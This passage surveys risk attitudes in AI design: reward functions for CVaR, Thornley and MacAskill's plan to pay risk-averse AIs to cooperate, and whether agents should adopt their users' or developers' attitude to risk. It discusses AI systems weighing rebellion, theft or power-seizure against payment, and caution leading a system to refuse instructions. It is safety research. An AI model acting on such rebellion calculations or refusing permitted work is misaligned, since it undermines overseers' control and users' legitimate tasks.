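The first term on the right acts as a reward, and e^(−αr) acts as a discount factor that depends on the step and lies between 0 and 1 as long as r is not negative. A square-root utility violates the axiom about time, but satisfies it once the state includes the stock. In an undiscounted task, the reward can then be the increase in utility at each step, in line with the reward construction of Ávila Pires and colleagues.

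Distorted expectations violate independence even when the state includes the stock, and rewarding reductions in the shortfall maximizes CVaR only if the threshold is right for the problem. So a designer can't specify in advance one reward function that expresses "maximize CVaR" for every problem. The theorem does not show that a designer's goals ought to satisfy the axioms, which is what Hammond and Machina disagreed about.

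### A proposal to train risk-averse AI systems

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal is a safeguard in case an AI system turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. Developers would pay AI systems for cooperating and train them to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Suppose that a system gives a rebellion probability q of success, with an enormous prize, and gives its developers probability p of keeping their promise to pay. If failure and non-payment both leave it with nothing, it prefers to cooperate when the payment exceeds

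$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$$

With p = 0.51, q = 0.5 and α = 0.01, a payment of about $394 is enough, or a continuing wage of about 10 cents a day. No payment works if the system thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as being paid, so the proposal is meant for systems that are not yet sure they would win.

Small payments are enough because exponential utility has an upper limit, which most distorted expectations lack. With the cubic risk function r(p) = p³, the payment would have to be 94 percent of the prize. CVaR's results vary erratically with its level. At level 0.6 the payment must be 91 percent of the prize, at level 0.5 any payment is enough, and at level 0.3 both options are worth 0.

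Thornley and MacAskill give other reasons to prefer exponential utility to rank-dependent theories. One is that independent risks elsewhere do not affect the choices of an agent with exponential utility, so a trainer can tell which choice to reward without knowing what else the agent expects to receive. Distorted expectations lack this property. In the earlier example, an unrelated coin flip reversed a CVaR agent's choice between a sure loss and a gamble.

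They add that an exponential agent has no reason to abandon its preferences, since it satisfies the expected utility axioms and nobody can exploit it in the usual ways. The threshold agent also avoids the exploitation described above, but only while it keeps its original threshold. A capable system that reconsidered its plans from scratch might not keep that threshold, so the case for exponential utility seems sound on this point.

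The main uncertainty is whether training would work, because developers can only afford to train on small gambles, while the choice that matters has enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied this gap by using several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, choose cautiously when the stakes are low. Thornley and MacAskill, who cite the study as their own early work, say that the caution carried over to astronomical stakes substantially but imperfectly. They acknowledge that even success on gambles of $100,000 would leave a huge gap between those stakes and the stakes of a real opportunity to seize power.

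More caution isn't always safer. A system with α = 0.01 prefers a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10, but a more cautious system with α = 1 prefers to steal. Exponential caution about disasters could also lead a system to refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of one, so Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining such caution with the goal of maximizing human welfare without other constraints.

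A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different worry, that cautious systems would rebel only once nobody could stop them, so there would be no failed attempts to serve as warnings. The reply was that a system that reveals its real goals in exchange for payment would provide similar evidence without the damage. Another reply, in an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, was that people might dismiss a failed attempt as one company's mistake.

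### Whose attitude to risk

Most AI agents will act for someone whose attitude to risk may differ from that of the agent's developer. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two designs. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude, and users choose among tools much as savers choose among investment funds.

Which design is better depends partly on why people care about risk. If a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, the client has still lost something if she minds the risk itself, but not if her caution is only a means to having money. The proxy design accounts for an aversion to risk itself, but it can also copy a user's mistakes. For example, a saver who insists on safety in every investment will probably retire with less.

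Buchak proposes that when a user's attitude to risk is unknown, we assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to get the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain, and that treating losses as worse is already a form of risk aversion. The objection seems right for investments, where a missed gain can cost a client as much as a loss. It is weaker for seatbelts, because an injury is much worse than a delay.

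A developer's attitude to risk is a poor guide to what users should want. If an agent makes one independent decision for each of a million users, good and bad luck nearly cancel in the total, so a developer who looks only at the total has reason to be risk-neutral, but each user gets only one result. The total is risky too if all copies of the agent share a flaw, because they may fail together.

An agent's caution may also reflect its own resource limits, which its user may not share. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, note that a utility-driven agent behaves differently when it could be shut down for running out of resources.

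Other people bear some of the risk too. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late, so their self-driving car goes 30 mph over the speed limit. The car's driving accurately reflects its user's risk aversion but is reckless toward everyone else on the road. The user's attitude is a reasonable guide to risks that fall on the user, but a developer or regulator needs to set a separate limit, which the user can't relax, on risks to others.

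Matching users closely may not be practical. People's actual behavior is better evidence of their attitude to risk than their answers about hypothetical gambles, and general self-reports are more reliable than elicited preferences among lotteries. Because the best available data are coarse, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that assigning users to a few preset risk classes may work better than training an agent to imitate each user.
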